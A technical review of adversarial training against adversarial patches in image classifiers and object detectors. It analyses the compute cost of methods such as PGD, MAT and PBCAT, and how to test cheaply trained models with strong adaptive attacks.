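# Reducing the compute cost of adversarial patch generation during training

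## Adversarial patches and adversarial training

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that overwrites a small region of an image and makes a computer-vision model fail. The model may be a classifier, which gives a whole image one label, or an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels the boxes. An attacker finds the pattern by optimization, starting from random pixels and repeatedly changing them in the direction that raises the model's error. Adversarial training, the defence with the best record so far, runs this search while the model is being trained. At every training step, the trainer makes new patches against the current model, and the model learns to label the patched images correctly.

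The amount of computation needed to search for attacks limited adversarial training from the start. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that earlier training on attacked images had been impractical because each image needed its own slow optimization. They proposed a faster attack. Later work on patches makes the same trade, speeding up the search but possibly weakening the attack.

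### What a printed patch can do

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a small printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. The sticker is a universal patch. Brown and colleagues optimized it over many photographs, pasting it into each at a random position, size and angle, so an attacker can use it without knowing anything about the scene. An image-specific patch, by contrast, is optimized for only one image, so nothing ensures that it will work on others. It can, however, be far smaller than a universal patch. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that fools a classifier on most 32×32 images by changing a single pixel in each.

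Most research on adversarial images concerns faint noise spread over the whole picture rather than patches. The attacker may change every pixel, but each only slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's classification by moving each pixel by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can store. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains detectors against both attacks at once. It limits the noise to 4/255 of the brightness range but lets pixels inside a patch change by the entire range.

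Faint noise is awkward to use outside a computer, since it would have to cover everything the camera sees. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that many faintly altered pictures still fooled a classifier after being printed and rephotographed, but these were complete pictures. A patch needs only a sheet of paper somewhere in view. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes printed patches that hide the person carrying them from YOLO, a widely used family of detectors.

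For cars the evidence is more mixed. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car showed no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely cause is that many of these cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it, so a hiding patch has to work at every moment when the camera might detect the sign, while a patch that creates a false sign has to work only once. The attackers also had no access to the cars' own models and optimized their patches on public ones. Newer attacks try to overcome this limitation. Zhu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial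 Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimize one patch over several detectors so that it also works on unseen ones. The low average success rate is therefore a weak reason to leave a model undefended.

### The patch formula

Let $x$ be an image, stored as an array of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel and colour channel. Let $\delta$ be an array of the same shape that holds the pixels of the patch, and let $m$ be a mask, equal to 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the attacked image $\tilde{x}$ as

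$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Under the mask the first term vanishes and the patch replaces the image completely; outside it the image stays as it was. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, Rao and colleagues use patches of 8×8 pixels. These cover 6.25% of the image and leave the attacker 192 numbers to choose, each anywhere between 0 and 1. Since the formula consists of sums and products, gradients flow through it from the model's loss back to the patch.

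$A(x,\delta,r)$ denotes the image $x$ with patch $\delta$ pasted in at placement $r$, which specifies the patch's location and, in some attacks, its rotation and size.

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimization wrapped around a maximization. They wrote it for faint noise. For image-specific patches it becomes

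$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta,\,r}\; L\big(f_\theta(A(x,\delta,r)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $f_\theta$ is the model with those weights, which outputs a probability for each class. The true label is $y$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the output is and, for classifiers, is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. For each image, the inner maximization searches for the patch and placement that most increase the current model's loss, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep the loss low even with those patches. Many training methods draw $r$ at random instead of maximizing over it. Rao and colleagues also add the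 ordinary loss on clean images to preserve the model's accuracy when no patch is present.

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, state the problem for universal patches. In the same symbols it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\; r\sim\mathcal{R}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(A(x,\delta,r)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

with $\mathcal{R}$ the distribution of placements. The maximum now stands outside the average: a single $\delta$ has to serve for all images and all placements. To judge one candidate patch properly, the trainer has to run the model on many images. The best patch also depends on $\theta$, so the search has to start over whenever the weights move, and Metzen and colleagues call the direct solution of this problem intractable for that reason.

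An attacker who can choose a new patch for each image can always choose the universal one, so the loss in the image-specific problem is at least as high as in the universal problem. A model that does well against image-specific patches should therefore also do well against universal ones. Rao and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, where universal patches aimed at one class produced an error of 74.8% on a normally trained model and 9.1% on one trained with image-specific patches.

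Metzen and colleagues found a very different result on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. Their model trained on image-specific patches was only 6% accurate under the strongest universal attack. Their patches were larger, about 14% of the image, and their test attacks ran for 2,500 steps. But the inequality also holds only for the true maximum, and during training they searched for each patch with just five steps from random pixels. They say an ordinary search would need very many steps to produce patches as strong as those with a good starting point. Training can therefore give very little protection if its search for patches is too weak, even when the formula is right.

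### Signed gradient steps

Nearly every method for the inner maximization builds on one simple move. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, the list of numbers that tell how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. A small change $\eta$ then raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\eta_i$. If no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move each one by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient, which gains about $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, of Goodfellow and colleagues:

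$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

Computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch takes one forward pass, in which the model computes its output and loss from the input, and one backward pass, which works back through the layers from the loss to the gradients. Training uses the same two passes to compute gradients for the weights, and a single backward pass can compute both sets of gradients.

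Kurakin and colleagues repeated the move with a smaller step, computing a new gradient each time and clipping the pixels back into the permitted range. This is iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does the same in more general terms, with a projection onto whatever set of changes the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point, and the manual of a software library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), accordingly describes I-FGSM as PGD without the random start. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs: it is descent on the negative loss.) For a patch the permitted set is simply all pixel values from 0 to 1, so projection and clipping coincide, and attack step $k$ reads

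$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\; m\odot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big), \qquad k=0,\dots,K-1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\tilde{x}^{(k)}$ the image with the patch as it stands at step $k$, and $K$ the number of attack steps.

The argument for using the sign of the gradient holds only close to the starting point, where the loss is roughly linear. Faint noise stays close to that point, but a patch pixel can change from black to white, and the gradient may change direction several times along the way. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM noise with a large $\varepsilon$ overfitted to it and had no robustness against PGD. They tested noise rather than patches, but their result is a reason to doubt that one step from random pixels would be enough for a patch.

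### One training step

The simplest variant in Rao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, with randomly placed patches and $K=25$, shows the order of events.

1. The trainer draws a batch of 100 images with their labels and leaves half of them clean.
2. Each of the other 50 images gets a patch of random pixels at a random place near the border, where it cannot cover the object in the centre.
3. With the weights frozen, the trainer runs a forward pass on the patched images, then a backward pass to the patch pixels, moves each pixel by one signed step and clips it to the range from 0 to 1.
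4. The trainer repeats this 25 times and keeps, for each image, the patch that produced the highest loss.
5. A last forward and backward pass over clean and patched images together gives the gradients for the weights, and the optimizer updates the model.

The trainer then discards the 50 patches, and the next batch starts again from random pixels. The first 25 of the 26 rounds of passes produce patches that the model trains on only once.

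Step 5 needs justification because it treats the patches as fixed, even though they depend on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, which says that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem does not strictly apply, because neural networks are not quite smooth and the search finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. Training evidently tolerates some error in the maximum, and every method that uses less compute depends on that tolerance.

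Adversarial training still needs some search for effective patches. Rao and colleagues also trained a model on patches filled with random values, which require no optimization. Under a strong attack with randomly placed patches, this model failed on 99.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 100% for the undefended model and 60.9% for the model trained by the steps above.

### How the results are scored

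The main score for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still labels correctly; robust error is the remainder. In *ImageNet-Patch*, a set of ready-made patches for quick tests, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) distinguish robust accuracy from the attack's success rate, the share of images to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label. The distinction matters because, in their tests, models trained against faint noise almost never gave that label but lost about as much accuracy as ordinary models.

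Robust accuracy is also meaningless unless the attack is specified. One of Mądry and colleagues' networks, trained on images with faint noise generated by seven steps of PGD, labelled 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With the same weights, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Detectors need a score that covers boxes as well as labels. A detection is correct if its label is right and its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision (AP) summarizes precision over all levels of recall for one class, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. AP50 is AP with a required overlap of 50%.

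A detector's mAP falls when it misses objects and also when it reports objects that are not there, so mAP can show damage that recall does not. Metzen and colleagues tested an undefended traffic-light detector with a universal patch covering 0.45% of the image. Mean recall fell from 0.47 to 0.37, but mAP fell from 0.41 to 0.09, so false detections must account for much of the harm.

A trainer can reduce the compute used to generate patches by running fewer attack steps, sharing one patch across many images, or starting from patches computed in an earlier step. Each of these shortcuts makes the inner maximum less exact, and an attacker who later optimizes a patch against the finished model need not take them. The question for each method is which part of the patch search the trainer can skip, share or reuse without leaving the model vulnerable to a stronger patch.

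## Why optimizing a patch for every batch multiplies training cost

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per model update. Call their costs $c_f$ and $c_b$. Each attack step needs the same two passes, and after $K$ steps the model still needs its own update, so the total is

$$(K+1)(c_f+c_b)$$

instead of $c_f+c_b$. Metzen and colleagues give this formula for adversarial training with $K$ steps of PGD. Five attack steps make an update six times as expensive. The steps also have to run one after another, since each of them computes its gradient at the patch that the step before produced. Extra processors can make a step faster, but they cannot run step 10 before step 9.

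The formula assumes that the trainer attacks every image in the batch, and does so once. More generally, suppose that the model trains on batches of $B$ images, that each attack step uses $N$ images, and that the trainer repeats the whole attack from $s$ different starting points. An update then costs

$$1+\frac{s\,K\,N}{B}$$

times as much as an ordinary one. With $N=B$ and $s=1$ this is $K+1$ again. Rao and colleagues attack only half of each batch, so their 25 steps and the model update together cost 13.5 ordinary updates rather than 26 (arithmetic).

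### Predicted and measured training times

Metzen and colleagues timed training on Tiny ImageNet with a single Nvidia V100 graphics card. Standard training took about 11 hours. Their meta adversarial training (MAT), which starts each patch search from stored patches, took about two days with $K=5$, one hour more than ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training took about 4.3 times as long as standard training, less than the factor of six, or 66 hours, expected from the pass count.

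Part of the gap probably comes from the backward pass. In ordinary training, this pass computes two gradients at each layer: one for the layer's input, which it needs to continue backwards, and one for the layer's weights. An attack step doesn't update the weights, so it can skip the second gradient. By a common rule of thumb, computing each gradient takes about as much work as the forward pass, so an attack step takes roughly two thirds of the work of an ordinary update. Five attack steps and one model update then take as much work as $5\times\tfrac{2}{3}+1\approx 4.3$ ordinary updates. The close agreement may be partly luck, since "about two days" is a rounded figure. Work done only once per update, such as loading the images, also keeps the ratio below six.

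The measured one-hour difference between MAT and ordinary adversarial training fits $F=1$, where MAT starts each search from a randomly chosen stored patch and needs no extra passes. For $F>1$, MAT first tries $F$ stored patches on an image and continues with the one that gives the highest loss, which adds $F$ forward passes. The most robust version used $F=5$, and by the same rule of thumb its five extra passes would add about 18 hours. Metzen and colleagues do not state which version they timed, although they describe the extra computation for $F=5$ as small.

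A second measurement comes from Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022), who trained a driving detector that takes four successive camera frames as input in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*. With five PGD steps per update, training took five times as long as for the undefended baseline. They report the same ratio for both of their driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and for both patches and faint noise. They kept the number of steps, $K$, small to limit computation, and had to raise the attack's learning rate drastically for five steps to work at all.

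In both cases, $K+1$ somewhat overstates the training time. It is still a fair basis for comparing methods if forward-only passes are counted separately from full forward and backward passes.

### Patch locations and restarts

The gradient shows how to change a patch's pixels but not directly where to put the patch, because a patch moves by whole pixels. The usual solution is to try several locations and compare the losses. Each trial requires a forward pass but no backward pass.

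Rao and colleagues run these trials within every attack step. Shifting the patch in one random direction doubles the number of forward passes, and trying all four directions multiplies it by five. With 25 attack steps, the full search takes 125 forward passes, but still only 25 backward passes. When Rao and colleagues limited each attack to 50 forward passes on CIFAR-10, training with the full search produced a less robust model than placing patches at random. Random placement allowed 50 steps, and the trained model had a robust error of 35.7% under their full location-optimizing attack. The full search allowed only ten steps, and the robust error was 56.5%.

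A trainer can also choose the patch's location before optimizing its pixels, as Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) did in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They slide a plain grey rectangle over the image, keep the position with the highest loss, and run PGD only there. On 224×224 photographs of faces, they move the rectangle five pixels at a time, so a 70×70 rectangle has 31 × 31 = 961 possible positions. The search takes 961 forward passes, followed by 30 or 50 attack steps. Running 50 steps of PGD at every position would take 961 × 50 = 48,050 attack steps per image. The search still takes far more forward passes than the attack steps do, so Wu and colleagues also tested a version that uses the image gradient to shortlist 30 positions.

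Some models may not need a search over patch positions. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried a universal patch in 33 positions against their driving detector, and average precision varied by only a few percentage points.

Each restart repeats the entire attack, so the computation grows with the number of restarts. Rao and colleagues train with a single start but test with 30 restarts of 100 steps and another three of 1,000 steps, for a total of 6,000 steps per image. The additional restarts find better patches. Against a model trained on randomly placed patches, increasing the number of 100-step restarts from three to 30 raised the robust error from 18.1% to 33.0%. But by our calculation, using the complete test attack during training would make each model update take about as much computation as 3,000 ordinary updates, instead of 13.5. Restarts, unlike attack steps, don't depend on one another,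 and neither do the trial locations within one search. Both can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

### One patch for many images

For a universal patch, each attack step follows the gradient of an average,

$$\nabla_\delta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(A(x_i,\delta,r_i)),\,y_i\big),$$

where each image $x_i$ has its own label $y_i$ and placement $r_i$. This takes a forward and backward pass over $N$ images. One might expect it to be $N$ times as expensive as an image-specific attack, but on a given batch the two cost the same per step. In one case the passes improve a single shared patch, and in the other they improve a separate patch for every image.

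The extra computation comes from the many steps and different images needed to optimize a patch. If the search uses the same few images throughout, the patch will fit those images and may fail on others. The attack that Metzen and colleagues use for testing draws new images and placements at every step. It runs for 2,500 steps with 64 images in each, so a single patch requires 160,000 single-image forward and backward passes through the model.

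Metzen and colleagues train their model on batches of 128 images, so the attack's 160,000 image passes equal 1,250 ordinary updates. Running the full attack before every update would make each update take 1,251 times as long, extending standard training from 11 hours to 13,761 hours, or roughly 1.6 years, on the same graphics card. Even if an attack step takes only two thirds as long as an ordinary update, training would still take more than a year. This estimate excludes tuning, in which they try 21 combinations of step size and momentum for each model they test to find the strongest attack.

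Optimizing a patch against an object detector takes even longer. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) needed about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia RTX 4090 to optimize one universal patch against the YOLOv10 detector. At that speed, optimizing a new patch for each of the first 1,000 model updates would take about 146 days. They attribute the long running time to a technical limitation of their optimization procedure, so a better implementation might be faster, but it would have to be several orders of magnitude faster to be practical at every update.

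### Why old patches go stale

The obvious saving would be to optimize a patch once and keep it. The trouble is that training works against exactly the patches it uses. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, computed on images that carry a fixed patch $\delta$. A small update from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g$ changes the loss on those images to about

$$L(\theta-\eta g,\,\delta)\approx L(\theta,\delta)-\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

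Training lowers the loss on the old patch but may not lower it as much on patches the model has not seen, and one of those may now be the most harmful. The loss on the old patch is therefore only a lower bound on the current inner maximum, and the bound can become very loose as training goes on.

Bayer and colleagues observed the effect over several rounds. In each round, they trained a detector for 100 epochs on existing patches and then optimized new patches against that detector. They measured damage as the loss in average precision for persons, compared with plain grey squares in the same places. When they made one patch per round and trained only on the newest, the loss averaged 0.10, from 0.52, over all pairings of detectors and patches. Later patches did more damage on average than those from the first round.

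With three new patches per round, detectors trained on the newest patches also did worse against the previous round's patches than their predecessors had. This effect disappeared when Bayer and colleagues kept all earlier patches in the training set, so old patches are evidently worth keeping alongside new ones. But newly optimized patches still reduced the accuracy of the hardened detectors. The size of the effect is uncertain because Bayer and colleagues optimized the patches on a small set of pedestrian photographs but trained the detectors on COCO, a much larger general collection, and they warn that this mismatch may have affected the results.

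Pavlitskaya and colleagues more directly compared reusing patches with generating new ones. They optimized a pool of universal patches against the undefended detector, then trained a model with patches drawn at random from that pool. Training took about as long as usual. On nuScenes, with cars and pedestrians as classes, newly optimized universal patches reduced the undefended detector's mAP from 27.55% to 0.98%. Under attack, the detector trained on the old pool had an mAP of 9.13%, and the one trained with five PGD steps per update had 17.95%. Reuse gave about half the protection at a fifth of the training time. But the five-step attack also made a new patch for each sequence of four frames instead of using universal patches, so the comparison does not isolate how much of the loss in protection is due to stale patches.

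A single update changes the weights only slightly, and Metzen and colleagues point out that the patch searches before and after it are therefore closely related. The patch from the previous step can be a good starting point for a new search even when it is no longer effective enough to reuse without one.

### Several objects in one image

A detector's input often contains many objects, and an attacker may put a patch on each. Li and colleagues, whose method PBCAT trains detectors against such attacks, argue that the earlier methods then need too much compute to be practical. They list the number of passes per training step for $n$ objects, $k$ attack steps, $t$ candidate locations and $p$ candidate patches. The second column below shows their counts, and the other two show a recount that separates forward from backward passes and includes the model update. The recount assumes that all patches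 share one gradient and that the trainer tries locations and candidate patches for one object at a time.

| Method | Count by Li and colleagues | Recount: forward passes | Recount: backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location search within each step (Rao and colleagues) | $n\,k\,(1+t)$ | $k(1+nt)+1$ | $k+1$ |
| Location search before the steps (Wu and colleagues) | $n\,(t+k)$ | $nt+k+1$ | $k+1$ |
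| MAT (Metzen and colleagues) | $n\,(p+1)$ | $np+k+1$ for $p>1$ | $k+1$ |
| PBCAT | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A trainer can optimize the pixels of all $n$ patches together, without the factor of $n$, because one backward pass to the input gives the gradient for every pixel of the image, including those under each patch. Li and colleagues do this in their pseudocode for PBCAT, which computes one gradient over the whole image and updates the patches with its sign. A trainer can do the same in each step of an ordinary PGD attack. For ten objects with randomly placed patches and ten attack steps, Li and colleagues' count gives 100 passes. With a shared gradient, the trainer needs 11, including the model update.

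The factor for the location search is more reasonable. If the trainer tests four shifts for each of ten objects separately, every attack step needs 40 extra forward passes. The trainer might be able to shift all ten patches at once and compare each object's part of the loss, which would need only four extra passes. This would ignore each patch's effect on neighbouring objects, and these papers include no test of this method.

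The entry for MAT also disagrees with the formula that Metzen and colleagues give for their own method. Here $p$ is their $F$, the number of stored patches tried before a search, not the size of the full pool, which held 1,000 patches on Tiny ImageNet. Li and colleagues count the search as a single step and so leave out $K$. For one object, with five candidates and five attack steps, they count six passes, while Metzen and colleagues' formula gives 11 forward and six backward passes. With a single random candidate, the counts are two for Li and colleagues and six for Metzen and colleagues. The entry therefore understates MAT's compute cost for images with one object.

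For images with many objects, the factor $n$ can have the opposite effect. Metzen and colleagues themselves applied MAT to a detector, using one patch per image, one candidate and three attack steps. Each update took four forward and four backward passes, regardless of how many traffic lights the image contained.

PBCAT correctly reports a count of one, but that count covers only a single attack step per model update. The method computes the patch gradient and the weight gradient in the same backward pass, so the attack and the training must use the same loss. Pavlitskaya and colleagues rejected this sharing because they wanted patches that make objects vanish, which need a separate loss. Where sharing is possible, PBCAT still needs the least compute of any method in the table. With randomly placed patches, ordinary PGD training takes about $K+1$ times as much compute as PBCAT, regardless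 of the number of objects.

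## How to test a model that was trained cheaply

Pass counts measure how much compute a training method uses. A model's apparent robustness depends on the attack used to test it, and a weak attack can make a method that uses little compute look as good as one that uses much more.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, knowing how it works and restricted only by the threat model. The threat model states what the attacker knows and may change. In the patch experiments here, the attacker usually knows the model's weights and may put any pixel values into a region of fixed size. Athalye and colleagues argue against artificial limits on the attacker's computation, such as allowing fewer than several thousand steps. They reason that a model is no more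 robust than another just because finding a harmful image takes ten seconds instead of one. This rule is sensible for patches because the attacker searches only once, against fixed weights, while the trainer has to search again at every update.

A strong test runs several attacks, and it matters how the tester combines them. Let $c_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the model labels image $x_i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks,

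$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} c_a(x_i)\;\le\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_a(x_i).$$

With image-specific patches, the attacker can choose the best attack for each image, so the left-hand side is the correct robust accuracy. If two attacks each fool a different half of the images, robust accuracy is 0%, although accuracy under either attack alone is 50%. Rao and colleagues combine their 33 restarts in this way. With a universal patch, the attacker must use the same patch on every image, so the right-hand side is correct. Metzen and colleagues therefore report the lowest accuracy over all their attacks.

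### Why a weak test gives good scores

A model trained on patches from a short search learns to resist patches of that kind. A tester who runs the same search gets the same kind of patches, so the model does well even if other patches would fool it.

The number of steps also limits how far the search can go, because $K$ signed steps of size $\alpha$ can move a pixel by at most $K\alpha$. This may partly explain the 6% accuracy of the model that Metzen and colleagues trained on image-specific patches by ordinary adversarial training. They drew $\alpha$ for each image from a log-uniform distribution between 0.0001 and 0.1. The median is about 0.003, so in half of the training patches, five steps moved no pixel by more than about 0.016. This is roughly what PBCAT allows for faint noise. Larger steps might have made this baseline considerably stronger.

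A robust accuracy can be too high for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

The model may have overfitted to certain patches. Rao and colleagues trained one model on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs, with the patch always in the same place. Its robust error was 3.0% for patches in that place and 85.6% for patches in random places. Even a model trained on patches of unoptimized random pixels had a lower robust error for random places, 69.2%. *IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches for training, raises the same concern about adversarial training in general, because the training patches tend to have particular locations and shapes and the model may resist only those. A model that has overfitted in this way needs more varied patches in training.

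Another possibility is gradient masking, where harmful patches exist but following the model's gradient does not lead the attacker to them. Some defences cause this by design, for example by processing the image in a way that has no usable gradient. A model can also learn it during training, because a gradient that points the wrong way produces harmless patches and thus a low training loss. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against small changes to the whole image and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was not among the seven.

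One of the broken defences also shows the danger of training with a weak attack. It encodes each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones, which blocks the ordinary gradient, so its inventors trained it with seven steps of a substitute attack. The defended model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% under that attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding in the backward pass. An adversarially trained model without the encoding kept about 50%. The inventors' own results already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure. Images optimized against a different model had reduced the accuracy to 67%, so an attack without access to the defended model's gradients had worked better than the attack with access.

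Finally, the tester may have tuned the attack badly. In that case, a better step size is enough to show that the model is not robust. Metzen and colleagues found that very few attack settings did serious damage to their ordinary adversarially trained model when the search began from random pixels. A tester who tried only one setting would probably have called the model robust.

An attack described as adaptive can still have any of these errors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used only known techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many combinations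 of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Their explanation, which applies directly to low-compute training, is that a model will not resist a stronger attack if the attack used in training does not reliably find harmful inputs.

### More attack steps and restarts

Rao and colleagues measured how attack effort affects robust error on CIFAR-10. All the patches in this test had random locations, and adversarial training used patches made with 25 attack steps and a single start. The table gives the robust error in percent. Each attack had three restarts, except in the last column.

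| Patches in training | 10 steps | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 steps, 30 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random pixels, not optimized | 54.7 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Optimized, fixed location | 31.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| Optimized, random location | 16.4 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 | 33.0 |

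For the model trained on randomly placed patches, the error hardly changes between 10 and 50 attack steps, but at 1,000 steps it is more than three times as high. A tester who stopped at 50 steps could easily conclude that the attack had converged. The error rose by 19 percentage points between 500 and 1,000 steps, so an even longer attack would probably raise it further. Training apparently removed the harmful patches that a short search can reach from random pixels, but not those farther away.

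A test needs long runs as well as many restarts. Thirty restarts of 100 steps and three restarts of 1,000 steps both take 3,000 steps per image, but on this model the long runs produced an error of 57.2% and the short ones 33.0%. For the model trained with a fixed patch location, the two were almost equal, perhaps because each restart also tries a new location and that model is weak at most locations. For the model trained on random pixels, the short runs were slightly better.

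Rao and colleagues read these results more favourably. They say the model is appreciably robust to attacks much stronger than the one used in training, and that an attacker needs significant computation to raise the error. The first claim holds up to about 100 steps. The second is true, but requiring more computation does not count as robustness under Athalye and colleagues' rule, and 3,000 steps on a 32×32 image is not much computation for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

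Weak tests can also rank training methods in the wrong order. Rao and colleagues trained another model with random one-direction shifts of the patch. In a test with 50 steps and three restarts, its robust error was 18.4%, worse than the 16.8% of the model trained without shifts. In the full test with 33 restarts, its error was 54.2%, better than the 60.9% of the model without shifts. A third model, trained with shifts in all four directions, was 2.6 points better than the model without shifts in the weak test and 21.3 points better in the full test.

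### A test recipe for universal patches

Metzen and colleagues' main attack is stochastic projected gradient descent (S-PGD), which takes 2,500 signed steps, each on 64 new images. If the images were fixed, the patch could overfit to them and make the model seem more robust than it is. Their training method can use the same image throughout a search because each search takes no more than about ten steps.

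The 21 settings tried for each model combine seven step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.1 with a momentum of 0, 0.9 or 0.99. Momentum makes a step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one, which smooths out random variation between batches. The step size shrinks exponentially to 1% of its initial value over the 2,500 steps. With the smallest step size and no momentum, a pixel can therefore change by only about 0.05 in total (our calculation), so some settings barely change the initial patch. Others may overshoot, so trying the whole grid guards against bad tuning.

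Testers also vary the patch's starting point, using both random pixels and real images cropped or shrunk to the size of the patch. Real images work better as starting points if the tester samples many and keeps the one that causes the highest loss. Starting from real images catches models that have overfitted to patches grown from random pixels. In the clearest case, a model trained with universal adversarial training (UAT), which updates a single patch alongside the model, was 41% accurate against attacks that started from random pixels but 9% accurate against those that started from real images. The testers did not start from the patches that MAT had stored during training, since this could have biased the results.

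Another variant passes the patch through a low-pass filter before pasting it into the image. The filter converts the patch to spatial frequencies, deletes those above a cutoff and converts it back, which removes fine detail. Although this leaves the attack fewer patches to choose from, it can make the search easier, so the attack may find a stronger patch. The effect depends on the model. Filtering made the attack stronger against a version of MAT that began with random patches, but weaker against the ordinary adversarially trained model, which was 12% accurate against filtered patches and 6% against unfiltered ones.

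The last variant reuses patches from earlier in training. Metzen and colleagues attack the model after every epoch, starting from whichever earlier patch now causes the highest loss. After every fifth epoch, they also run an attack that starts from random pixels. A patch found early in training may still fool the finished model even though a new search no longer finds it. The new search may fail because of masked gradients or a poor starting point, but the model is vulnerable either way. The tester needs access to the model throughout training, so this variant cannot be applied to a finished model alone.

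None of the four variants was the strongest against every model, which is the best argument for running all of them.

### A search without gradients

If masked gradients are the problem, tuning a gradient attack may not help. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduces Patch-RS, an attack that needs only the model's output scores. It starts with a patch of randomly placed squares in extreme colours. At each iteration it either moves the patch to a random nearby location or recolours a random square within it, runs one forward pass, and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to an error. The moves and squares shrink as the search goes on, and in the last phase the attack changes single colour channels. For universal patches, Croce and colleagues compute the loss on 30 images at a time and replace the images and placements every 10,000 queries.

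On ordinary models, a gradient attack should do better than Patch-RS. With 20×20 patches on 224×224 photographs, Patch-RS fooled a VGG network on 87.8% of images and a ResNet on 79.5% within a limit of 10,000 queries, while the gradient attack of Rao and colleagues fooled them on 98.3% and 82.2%. If Patch-RS does better than the gradient attack on a defended model, the gradient attack has failed in some way.

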